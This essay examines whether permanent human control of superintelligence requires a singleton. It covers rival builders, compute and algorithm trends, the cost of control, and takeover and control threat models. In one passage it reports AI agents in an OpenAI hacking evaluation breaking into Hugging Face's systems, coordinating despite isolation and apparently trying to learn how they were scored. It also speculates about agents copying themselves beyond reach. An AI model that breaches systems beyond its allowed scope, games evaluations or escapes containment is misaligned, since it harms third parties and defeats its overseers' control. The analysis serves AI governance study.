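# Whether permanent control of superintelligence requires a singleton that prevents uncontrolled rivals

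## The argument that keeping control means stopping every rival

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks. Much AI safety research aims to let identified humans control such a system, meaning that they can direct, correct and stop it, whatever it would otherwise do. Suppose one company or government has a superintelligence and can keep it obedient. Other people may still build their own, perhaps with less care. Some writers have concluded that human control can then last only if a single authority, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, prevents uncontrolled systems from appearing anywhere.

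To an actor that controls a superintelligence, a rival is any other superintelligence it doesn't command, whether that system obeys someone else or nobody. An uncontrolled rival is one that no human can reliably direct, correct or stop. If two hostile governments each have an obedient superintelligence, each government faces a rival, and the situation may be very dangerous, but humans still control both systems.

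Who can have a superintelligence depends largely on who has the compute and the model weights. Compute is the computing work used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that hold what a system has learned. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough compute can run the system without paying to train it.

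Many writers on this subject discuss "aligned" AI rather than controlled AI. An aligned system has goals that match those of its makers, or of humanity, and it might behave well even if nobody could stop it. Control concerns who can overrule the system. The difference matters little to this argument, because the mere existence of an aligned or controlled system doesn't stop someone else from building something worse.

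### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Others can build superintelligences that are less controlled than the first actor's.
2. Such systems would outcompete controlled ones, or could defeat them.
3. Losing that contest ends human control.
4. Only an authority able to prevent rivals everywhere and indefinitely can avert this.
5. Such an authority is a singleton.

Anyone who accepts all five premises has to accept that lasting human control requires a singleton. The dispute is therefore about the premises, some of which are better supported than others.

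Premise 2 covers two mechanisms, being outcompeted and being defeated. Being outcompeted is economic and depends on the speed, capability or options an actor gives up to keep its system obedient. Being defeated involves an attack and depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to withstand an attacker who spends a given amount. Either can happen without the other, since a controlled system that gave up nothing might still fall to a cheap weapon, and controlled systems with perfect defences might still shrink to a tiny share of the world economy.

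The words "everywhere and indefinitely" in premise 4 also need justification. An uncontrolled system built on a small budget fifty years after the first obedient one would threaten human control only if it could overturn a civilisation that had had fifty years of help from obedient superintelligence. If it could, one such system would be enough to end human control, so enforcement would have to be perfect. Otherwise, enforcement that holds through the early years might be enough.

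### The exchange of 2013

Part of this reasoning predates the worry about obedient AI. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagined uploads, which are human minds scanned into software, handing more and more of their thinking to specialised modules that do it better. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking fall behind. This could end in a world with great wealth and intelligence but no conscious beings to enjoy them. Copying makes the competitive pressure severe, because a population of uploads might double within days, and its exponential growth would use up resources far faster than even expansion into space at the speed of light could add them.

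Bostrom concluded that if competition leads to such outcomes by default, humanity can avoid disaster only by taking control of its own evolution, which would require a singleton. He saw no strong reason to accept or reject that premise.

The version about AI control appeared in comments under "Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame", a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai on the discussion forum LessWrong. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates the post to 28 August 2013. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and FAI stands for friendly AI. Dai was criticising the idea that a small team could build a friendly AI whose safety would depend on the team's own answers to hard philosophical problems.

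Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that developers might not need those answers, because they could build machines that leave their human owners in charge and free to make further choices later. Dai answered that if AI improves gradually, so that no project gets far ahead, the main danger is competition, made worse by minds that anyone can copy. In Dai's view, human values would drift, in aggregate, towards whatever competition rewards, and only a singleton could prevent this.

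Christiano did not see why a singleton should be necessary and asked for a simple argument. Dai first argued that people with complicated values would hesitate to deploy each new kind of AI, and would lose control of the future to people who deployed it immediately. Some would deploy it immediately because they believe their values are easy to pass on to a machine, for instance if they just want to fill the universe with pleasure. Others would do so because they care mainly about quick rewards such as academic fame.

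Christiano agreed that values will drift if control is impossible, and that a singleton could help by blocking the technology. But he pointed out that a singleton could help with any technological risk this way, and that the same reasoning would have applied to progress in biology or physics, or to early explosives. He thought it fell far short of showing that nothing else would work. To locate the disagreement, he imagined an intervention that brought serious safety work forward by twice as much as it brought forward AI. He would tentatively welcome it, and at ten times as much he would call it a clear win. He thought Dai would consider it a loss at any ratio.

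Dai said this missed his point, which was that methods of control would always lag behind new AI systems. He expected AI to advance in spurts, each with a new architecture, and thought safety researchers could do little before they knew the architecture. At every spurt, careful developers would have to stop and work out how to control the new systems while careless ones continued. Because AIs are so easy to copy, even a short delay would let uncontrolled systems take over economic niches from humans and controlled AIs. Dai asked which alternative scenario Christiano had in mind.

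Dai's case rests largely on the delay recurring. If two economies of equal size both double every year, and the careful one misses a month of growth when a new architecture arrives, its share of the total falls to about 49 per cent and stays there. After twelve such delays its share is a third, and after sixty it is about 3 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative, but the careful economy loses a fixed fraction of the future if it is delayed once and nearly all of it if it is delayed at every step. Whether the delay recurs is an empirical question, and Dai described how AI develops without giving evidence that it develops that way. Christiano later gave a general reason to think the careful could keep up, the strategy-stealing assumption that humans can match any strategy of an unaligned AI.

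Dai's scenario also supports a weaker claim than premise 3. He allowed that people might keep secure rights to everything they already own on Earth while their share of future wealth shrinks. A person with 3 per cent of the world's wealth and a fully obedient superintelligence would still control that system, but would have lost most of their say over where the world goes. Human control would end only if the uncontrolled systems holding most of the wealth were also able and willing to take the rest. Whether they could again depends on the balance between attack and defence.

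### Barten's three ways out

Ten years later, Barten (2023) used a similar idea in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* to argue about where effort should go. Otto Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on public debate about existential risks. He supposes that somebody aligns a powerful AI. In his view, humanity is still safe only if no one can ever build an unaligned one, and the aligned AI does not stop anyone from building one merely by behaving well. He calls this the evolutionary nature of the problem.

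Barten finds three possible solutions. One is a "pivotal act", a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI for something the first aligned AI does to stop anyone from building an unaligned one. Yudkowsky's toy example is melting every GPU, the type of chip that most AI training runs on. Barten notes that the AI might have to keep destroying new hardware for ever, so the "act" may not be a single event.

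Another option is lasting regulation. Barten uses "regulation" to mean any measure that can limit any actor's access to advanced AI for any period. The last option is a balance between offence and defence that favours defence, so that aligned superintelligences can protect people from unaligned ones indefinitely. He adds that the list may be incomplete and that its items overlap. For example, a state that carried out a pivotal act would be imposing an extreme and illegal form of regulation, and regulators might rely on aligned AIs to do their work.

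He favours regulation himself. He expects offence to beat defence, and he thinks a successful pivotal act is less likely than international coordination. He argues that even a world with an aligned superintelligence would need rules to keep everyone else from running one unsafely. Rules strong enough for that could also bind the leading laboratories, which would amount to a pause. If governments can keep a pause in force, they have dealt with the danger without solving alignment.

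Commenters under the post disputed this for different reasons. One argued that a later unaligned AI would not be much of a threat, because an aligned AI that can do research and run industry could first expand to the technological frontier and build an industrial base in space. Any newcomer would then have too few resources to compete. On this view, the need for a permanent ban comes almost entirely from failures of alignment. Barten answered that an AI aligned to humans would need their consent before expanding like that, and that most people would find this frightening and want to limit it. This is a reasonable point about democratic politics, but it applies less to a government that fears a foreign rival more than its own AI.

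Another commenter thought the choice between a pivotal act and regulation was a false one. Regulation might give people time to develop many protective technologies. Each would lower the risk a little, and some would make the regulation easier to enforce. No single act or law would then have to be enough on its own.

Separate work on competition offers a similar list. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He gives the rise of agriculture as one example of such a change. A world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage could each, in principle, stop this competitive pressure, and he finds it hard to see what else would. A single authority is one item on this list and at most part of Barten's. Both lists therefore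 count against the word "only" in premise 4, unless the other items prove impossible or amount to singletons.

### What counts as a singleton

The second possibility is real because the term "singleton" is very broad. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He says this agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

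The definition leaves open who makes decisions and how. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine would be one if it were powerful enough that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom also counts some moral codes, even without a government. Suppose a code tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people accept it and can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, outsiders benefit from joining, and the code may become universal. It is then a singleton if it also prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society.

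The scope requirement, however, is strict. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

In the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on "singleton", Pablo requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent. On this loose reading, premise 5 is nearly true by definition, but the conclusion becomes much weaker. A durable treaty against uncontrolled superintelligence might count as a singleton, and "control requires a singleton" would mean little more than "control requires that humanity somehow coordinates". If "singleton" means a world government, the conclusion remains dramatic, but premise 4 becomes much harder to defend. People can switch between the two readings without noticing.

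States that ban uncontrolled superintelligence by treaty, but otherwise keep their own taxes, borders and armies, have no common agency with the second of Bostrom's two powers. The treaty also prescribes too little to be the kind of code Bostrom describes. It is better classed as an alternative to a singleton, though it might become one if its enforcement body kept gaining authority.

The defensive alternative is less clear-cut. If many actors can each protect themselves, the world stays multipolar, meaning that several independent actors hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. But the commenter who imagined an industrial base in space described one party with an insurmountable lead. Even if that party left every state's sovereignty alone, it could crush any challenge to its position, which is Bostrom's first power. It would very probably also have the second whenever it chose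 to use it.

Bostrom also puts forward a "singleton hypothesis", that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, and thinks it more likely true than not. This forecast could be right or wrong whether or not human control depends on a singleton.

### Owner, enforcer, ruler

People in this debate often confuse three conclusions: that superintelligence must have one owner, that there must be one enforcer against rivals, and that the world must have one ruler.

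An actor is the sole owner when nobody else has a superintelligence. A laboratory two years ahead of its competitors is the sole owner until they catch up, even if it has stopped no one. An enforcer can stop rivals wherever they appear, and it need not own a superintelligence. For example, the regulation that Barten has in mind could keep the technology from everybody, or it could permit several obedient systems and block only the uncontrolled ones. A ruler decides everything of importance, from taxes to who may speak in public.

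If all five premises are true, an enforcer is needed. It does not follow that the enforcer should be the only owner, and the premises have no bearing on taxes or speech. Bostrom describes something close to a pure enforcer, a superintelligent machine that secures a few background conditions such as safety and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. He stresses that a singleton can contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

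The three may be hard to separate in practice. Finding hidden projects might require a superintelligence, and an enforcer that has the only one has an obvious motive to prevent others. The step from enforcer to ruler is more worrying. A commenter on Barten's post asked for a mechanism that could block unaligned AI indefinitely but could not be used to stifle dissidents or seize wealth, and could not imagine one. The commenter also feared lock-in, a state of affairs that is practically impossible to reverse. Barten replied that he expected democracy and free expression to survive, with restrictions on some industries and researchers, as in many other fields, but he did not describe such a mechanism.

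The worry is hard to dismiss because the first power Bostrom gives a singleton is the power to prevent threats to its own supremacy. Those threats include a protest movement that wants to abolish the enforcer as well as a rogue AI. This need not be alarming in a democratic world republic, where the republic itself is supreme and voters can still replace the people who run it. If the enforcer is a company, an army or a machine, voters may not have that option.

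Each step of the argument can fail for reasons of its own.

| Step | Point in dispute | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Who can get the compute, the skills or stolen weights | Who could build a rival superintelligence, and how soon |
| Premise 2, on competition | How large the cost of control is, and whether it recurs | What it costs to keep a superintelligence under control |
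| Premises 2 and 3, on competition | Whether careful actors can keep their share of power | Whether obedient systems can copy what their rivals do |
| Premises 2 and 3, on attack | The offence-defence balance | Whether a controlled superintelligence could defend against an uncontrolled one |
| Premise 4, "only" | Whether a multipolar world can hold off uncontrolled rivals | Several nations, each with its own obedient superintelligence |
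| Premise 4, "only" | Whether states can check one another's compliance | How a treaty could check that nobody is training a superintelligence |
| Premise 4, "only" and "indefinitely" | Whether states would join, and stay | Why states would join such a treaty and how long it could last |
| Premise 5 | What kind of body could do the enforcing | Forms a single global authority could take |
| The conclusion | Whether the remedy is worse than the danger | The price in concentrated power |

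## Who could build a rival superintelligence, and how soon

Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so the evidence on premise 1, that others could build less controlled ones, comes from weaker systems. Researchers have measured how closely AI developers follow one another and how quickly the cost of reproducing a given capability falls.

The earliest rivals would probably be today's leading AI companies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 AI models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests). The best score rose by about 0.55 units a year. The ten best models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. If the leaders are still that close when one of them reaches superintelligence, the others may get there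 within months, whether or not they have worked out how to control it.

### Copies of an existing system

Stealing the weights could be even faster, because the thief would not have to train a model. Some of the developer's controls may be lost in the theft. Any inclination to obey that the system learned in training is stored in the weights, but the monitoring software, the access limits and the staff who can shut the system down stay behind. A government that stole a superintelligence would have good reason to rebuild these controls, which would make the copy a rival that obeys that government. A criminal group might lack the skill or patience to rebuild them.

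Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and the developer can't recall them. A user who dislikes the model's restraints can try to train them away, usually for far less than the original training cost. Some people would do this because they want a system that refuses nothing or because they object to anyone controlling an AI, and one such person would be enough to make premise 1 true.

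Open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. For each day in that period, they took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score, not just one that is statistically hard to tell apart. On Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the average gap was 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's earlier estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

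The true gap is probably larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers can't tune their models to, and the leading closed laboratories sometimes don't release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month gap nearly eight months. The gap also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

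Even eight months is not long to prepare for a superintelligence that anyone can download. But these figures reflect what developers currently choose to publish. A company could withhold a model it thought was dangerous, and a government could order a company to do so.

### Training one on a smaller budget

An actor that cannot copy a superintelligence has to train its own. Better algorithms and data keep lowering the compute needed to reach any given level of capability. The speed of this decline strongly affects how many actors could eventually build a superintelligence.

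Ho and colleagues estimated the rate with the equation C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability and F is the compute used to train it. The number k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. They got k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained at several sizes with the same recipe. With k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. However, the result is very sensitive to k. One Llama family alone gives a fourfold fall and another gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no fall to fiftyfold.

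*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, used a more direct method. For each of several capability levels, it fitted a line over time through the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median fall in the compute required was sixteenfold per year, and a weighted average was almost sixtyfold. Overall, the author expected a twentyfold fall per year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

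Readers of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on LessWrong challenged the method. The fitted rates for different capability levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, which suggests a lot of noise. Newer models may also look better than they are because their developers tuned them to the benchmarks. Many of these models reason at length before they answer, so some of the computation has moved from training to running. These problems are serious, but the disagreement about the rate itself was small. The main critic's forecast implied a fall of about thirteenfold over the next year.

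The older standard estimate, a threefold yearly fall, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). That earlier paper has the same lead author as the Rosetta Stone study and covers only the main phase of training between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all of these estimates and gives a best guess of a tenfold yearly fall, though it calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

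| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given | Fall over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 243-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 7,776-fold |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 100,000-fold |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 3.2 million-fold |

Suppose the first superintelligence takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train and costs $10 billion. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, someone could match it five years later with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for $41 million. If it falls sixfold a year, they would need 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and $1.3 million. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that OpenAI used more than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5. The 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP needed in the sixfold case is less than a quarter of Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cheaper chips would lower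 both costs further.

Perhaps a few dozen companies and governments could spend $10 billion on a single training run. Thousands of organisations could spend $41 million, and small firms and rich individuals could spend $1.3 million. If each actor has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its system under control, the chance that five actors all succeed is about 95 per cent. For five hundred actors it is below 1 per cent. This calculation treats their failures as independent, which is too pessimistic if they all copy the same reliable method. But a larger group is also more likely to include someone who doesn't want to keep their system under control.

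### Why the trend may not hold

All of these estimates describe systems far below superintelligence, and most of the recent ones rest on two or three years of data. A superintelligence must also need some minimum amount of compute, and nobody knows how close a five-year extrapolation would come to it.

Small developers may gain much less from better algorithms than large ones do. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for a widely quoted estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed. At small scales, the innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. Even with a generous allowance for those they didn't test, the total was below a hundredfold.

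Most of the missing progress seems to come from changes that help more in larger training runs. The most important is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformers behind current language models. In the experiments, transformers were about 8 times more efficient than LSTMs at reaching an easy target and 29 times more efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of several hundredfold. If future progress works the same way, the fall in the worked example should slow as the budget shrinks, because a small developer can't get gains that appear only in large runs.

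Epoch AI's review takes this seriously but notes that the experiments stayed below 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusion about large runs depends on extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000. The evidence from historical data is also mixed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for changes in how steeply performance improves with scale and found that they contributed very little. Ho and colleagues assumed that progress is the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test it. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at 10 to 50 times at large scale and finds that some advances help only at that scale.

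*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses an extreme version of the idea as C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Under this equation, once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't help a developer who can't get more compute. The paper also gives another possible explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers found algorithms that suit large runs because they were working on large runs. If so, people with little compute might find algorithms that suit small runs, and a shortage of chips would be less of an obstacle than the historical record suggests.

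The estimates may also overstate how easily an outsider could catch up with a secretive leader. Part of the measured progress comes from distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's review cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability with about 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Distillation only works if the larger model already exists and its outputs are available. Rivals can get those outputs when a company sells access to its best model, but not when it keeps a superintelligence to itself. Outsiders would still know that superintelligence was possible, and therefore that trying to build it was worth funding.

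### Followers who never catch up

Limited access to chips might keep the number of actors low even if the algorithms spread. A handful of firms design and make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on lithography machines from a single commercial supplier, the Dutch company ASML. An actor without access to that supply chain might have to smuggle chips, rent them or use worse ones. Gundlach and colleagues point out that if algorithmic progress depends on large training runs, a limit on chips would slow that progress too.

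Superintelligence might also need far more compute than the worked example assumes. Suppose it takes 10³² FLOP, ten thousand times as much. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, it will be 1.3 × 10²⁸ after five years, which is still more than the example's starting point. The higher requirement therefore delays rivals by only about five years at that rate, or a little over eight if the requirement falls threefold a year. It keeps rivals out permanently only if it stops falling at a level that few can afford.

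Another possibility is that small developers reach superintelligence but are by then too far behind the leader to matter much. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued against this in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They expected diminishing returns to compute to eventually bring all models close together in capability, even if some companies keep increasing their spending exponentially and others don't.

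*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) later showed that this depends on how one measures capability. Suppose a leader and a follower start with the same effective compute, C₀, a measure that accounts for better algorithms. If the follower's effective compute grows by a factor a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b, the gap in performance after t years is P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀), where P converts effective compute into performance. If P has an upper limit, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing. If P has no limit, then under mild conditions the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of effective compute, which is extremely slow.

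A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so a supercomputer has little left to gain against human players. But when two chess programs play each other, the one with more compute can keep its advantage.

The danger from rival superintelligences depends partly on whether they need only reach a fixed level of capability or have to outcompete a defender. If designing a pathogen that kills most people takes a fixed level of capability, many actors will eventually reach it, and restricting their compute will only delay them. If a rival has to defeat defences run by a better-funded superintelligence, it may fall further behind every year. Fogelson and colleagues say their framework can't settle whether this favours offence or defence, because the two may rely on different abilities.

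The leader could also pull away suddenly if its AI takes over AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. Epoch AI's review leans against this because better software probably needs more training compute to be of much use, but it still gives about a 15 per cent chance of something like a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. Such a leap might give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. But the leader would have to use that advantage against other developers to keep them from ever building their own superintelligence, which would make it the enforcer that the argument calls for.

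### Loss of control inside a leading laboratory

Even a careful leading developer could create an uncontrolled rival by losing control of its own system, during a test or while using it for research. That system would have the leader's full capability and perhaps access to its computers. This could happen without any fall in the price of compute.

An incident in July 2026 shows that uncontrolled action can start this way. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep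 them isolated from each other. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation was scored.

These agents were not superintelligent, and OpenAI regained control of them, so the incident produced no lasting rival. It does show that a leading laboratory can fail to contain its agents and take days to find out. Much more capable agents might use such a delay to copy themselves somewhere their developer can't reach.

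A monopoly also can't remove the danger. A single owner of all the world's superintelligence could stop everyone else from training, stealing or publishing one, but it would still have to control its own. A ban that also applied to the enforcer would avoid this problem.

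## What it costs to keep a superintelligence under control

An uncontrolled rival could overtake controlled systems without attacking anyone, by growing faster. Whether it would do so depends on how much actors give up to keep their own systems obedient. Nobody can yet measure this loss for a superintelligence, but we can work out how large it would have to be to matter, and several of its sources already exist in weaker systems.

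### A single delay and a lower growth rate

Suppose the resources of the controlled side and its rival both grow exponentially at a rate g, so that they multiply by e^(gt) in t years. If control pauses the controlled side's growth for a time L, the ratio of its resources to the rival's falls by a factor of e^(gL) and then stays constant. If control instead lowers the growth rate by a fraction τ, from g to (1 − τ)g, the ratio after t years is e^(−τgt) times its starting value, and it keeps shrinking for as long as growth lasts.

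Suppose the controlled side starts with 99 per cent of all resources, and resources double every year, so the growth rate g is about 0.69. A half-year delay leaves the controlled side with resources smaller by a factor of 1.41. Its advantage falls from 99 to 1 to 70 to 1, and it still holds 98.6 per cent of the total. If its growth rate is instead 10 per cent lower, its advantage shrinks by less than that in the first year, but the two sides are level after about 66 years. If its growth rate is 2 per cent lower, this takes about 331 years.

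| Reduction in growth rate (τ) | Years until the sides are equal | Controlled side's share after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 331 | 98.5% |
| 10% | 66 | 92.5% |
| 25% | 27 | 35% |
| 50% | 13 | 0.3% |

The years in the table depend on how fast resources double. Parity takes about 6.6/τ doublings regardless of how long each one lasts, so if a superintelligent economy doubles every month, 66 years becomes five and a half. The starting share matters less. If the uncontrolled side began with 0.01 per cent of resources instead of 1 per cent, a 10 per cent slowdown would bring parity after 133 years rather than 66.

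The result depends most on how long exponential growth lasts. If it ends after 30 years, a 10 per cent slowdown leaves the controlled side with 92.5 per cent of all resources. Growth would probably have to end before year 66, because 66 doublings multiply resources by about 7 × 10¹⁹. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun's entire output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, only 44 doublings more. If resources mean energy, the two sides would be using all of the Sun's output after about 48 years, and the controlled side would still hold about 77 per cent. The speed of light limits expansion beyond the solar system, so growth couldn't stay exponential for long after that. These physical limits would come too late to help an actor with a 25 per cent slowdown, who would have less than 2 per cent left by the time the two sides were using all of the Sun's output.

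The model also assumes that the two sides don't interact. Controlled actors could tax uncontrolled ones, copy their inventions or refuse to trade with them, and any of these would narrow the gap. The model also holds τ constant, although better methods of control might lower it, and assumes that both sides reinvest everything. People who spend part of their income on themselves would fall behind a machine that saves all of it, even if control cost nothing.

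The recurring delays that worried Wei Dai have the same effect as a lower growth rate. For example, a developer who makes no progress for three months of every year has a τ of 25 per cent. But a developer who keeps building the next system while testing the current one may stay three months behind without falling further back. The delays add up only if work on the next system can't start until the current one has passed its safety tests, for instance because the current one is supposed to do the research. This could become a serious problem once AI does most AI research, because a careful developer would hesitate to let an untested AI design its successor.

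### Waiting for people to approve

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2016) made an early and influential argument that control puts an actor at a disadvantage. In Gwern's terms, a tool AI only gives information and leaves people to act on it, as a route planner does, while an agent AI acts by itself. Some writers had hoped that people could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from tools, with much less danger. Gwern replied that agents would beat tools at both acting and thinking.

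The point about acting rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the remaining steps take up more of the total time. If people account for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed. More generally, if people take a fraction h of the total time, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/h.

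As AI gets faster, the same human check makes up a larger share of the time a task takes. Suppose an AI takes ten hours to do a task and a person then takes an hour to check the result. The check adds 10 per cent to the time. If a later AI does the task in six minutes, the same check makes it take eleven times as long.

Gwern also doubts that human checkers will remain useful. In "advanced chess", where each player has a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who supervise a better system for long enough lose their own skills, like drivers who follow a navigation app, and may end up introducing more errors than they correct.

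When thinking, an agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiments to run. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned to play like a professional from human games, but became superhuman only by playing against itself. In principle, an agent with enough data to learn when acting doesn't help should never do worse than a tool, because it can choose not to act. Gwern therefore expected people to prefer agents to tools unless the agents were considerably worse in other ways.

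AI companies have moved towards agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to user demand.

However, Gwern's argument is mainly about systems that wait for people, and control doesn't always require waiting. A trading program can make thousands of trades a second and still be under control, if it stays within fixed limits and its owners can correct it or switch it off. An AI that picks its own training examples doesn't obviously need permission for each one. Waiting is hard to avoid when a decision is important and irreversible, because stopping the system afterwards would be too late. How much waiting slows the system depends on how many such decisions there are and whether other work can continue in the meantime.

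Software companies already have too few people to check what AI produces. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to code that colleagues usually review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

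The company mostly dealt with this by having people review less. The share of pull requests that a person looked at fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Pull requests written by AI also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than similar ones by the same author in the same month.

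These figures allow a rough estimate of how much stricter control would have reduced the company's output. If the company had kept the share of pull requests with written comments at 39 per cent, without spending more time on review, it could have handled only about 1.7 times its early-2025 volume instead of 3.1 times, a loss of nearly half.

It is less clear whether the company was wrong to relax its checks. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, and they studied a single company that was unusually keen on AI. Their study is good evidence of how strongly people are pushed to stop checking work when it takes little effort to produce. It is weaker evidence of how much effort it would take to check a superintelligence, whose plans might be too complicated for any reviewer to follow, or might come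 with far better explanations than programmers give for their code.

The owners of a superintelligence could also hand most of the checking to other AIs, which would remove nearly all of the waiting. But this would preserve control only if those AIs could catch a superintelligence misbehaving and were themselves under control.

### When checking saves time

An AI that often does the wrong thing is uncompetitive as well as dangerous. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost it more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012, as an example of people failing to step in fast enough. The firm would have done much better with a slower system that worked.

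In the growth model, control is worthwhile when it slows growth less than the losses it prevents would. If resources double every year, losing half of them sets an operator back one year. An operator whose uncontrolled AI causes such a loss once a decade therefore grows 10 per cent more slowly in the long run. A competitor who accepts a 10 per cent slowdown to prevent these losses does just as well, and one who can prevent them with a 5 per cent slowdown gets ahead.

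*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment on the effects of trusting a system too much. Reviewers checked briefs that a drafter with a 30 per cent error rate had written for a client. When told the true rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When told the rate was 3 per cent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. Skipping the checks saved 21 minutes per draft. The experiment's instructions counted each error as a loss of 600 minutes, so the errors that got through lost an average of 135 minutes per draft. Checking was clearly worthwhile, but it would have taken more time than it saved if each error had lost less than about 95 minutes.

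This only works if the losses fall on whoever skipped the checks. They can also fall on another company, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Liability law could shift such losses back to the developer, but only where courts can find it and make it pay.

A more serious limit is that competition penalizes AI systems for incompetence but not for disobedience. A superintelligence that skilfully pursues its own goals may run factories and laboratories perfectly well and grow as fast as ever, even though the humans who built it get none of what they hoped for. Competitive pressure therefore gives developers much more reason to make AI reliable than to keep the ability to stop an AI that already works well.

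### Testing each new generation

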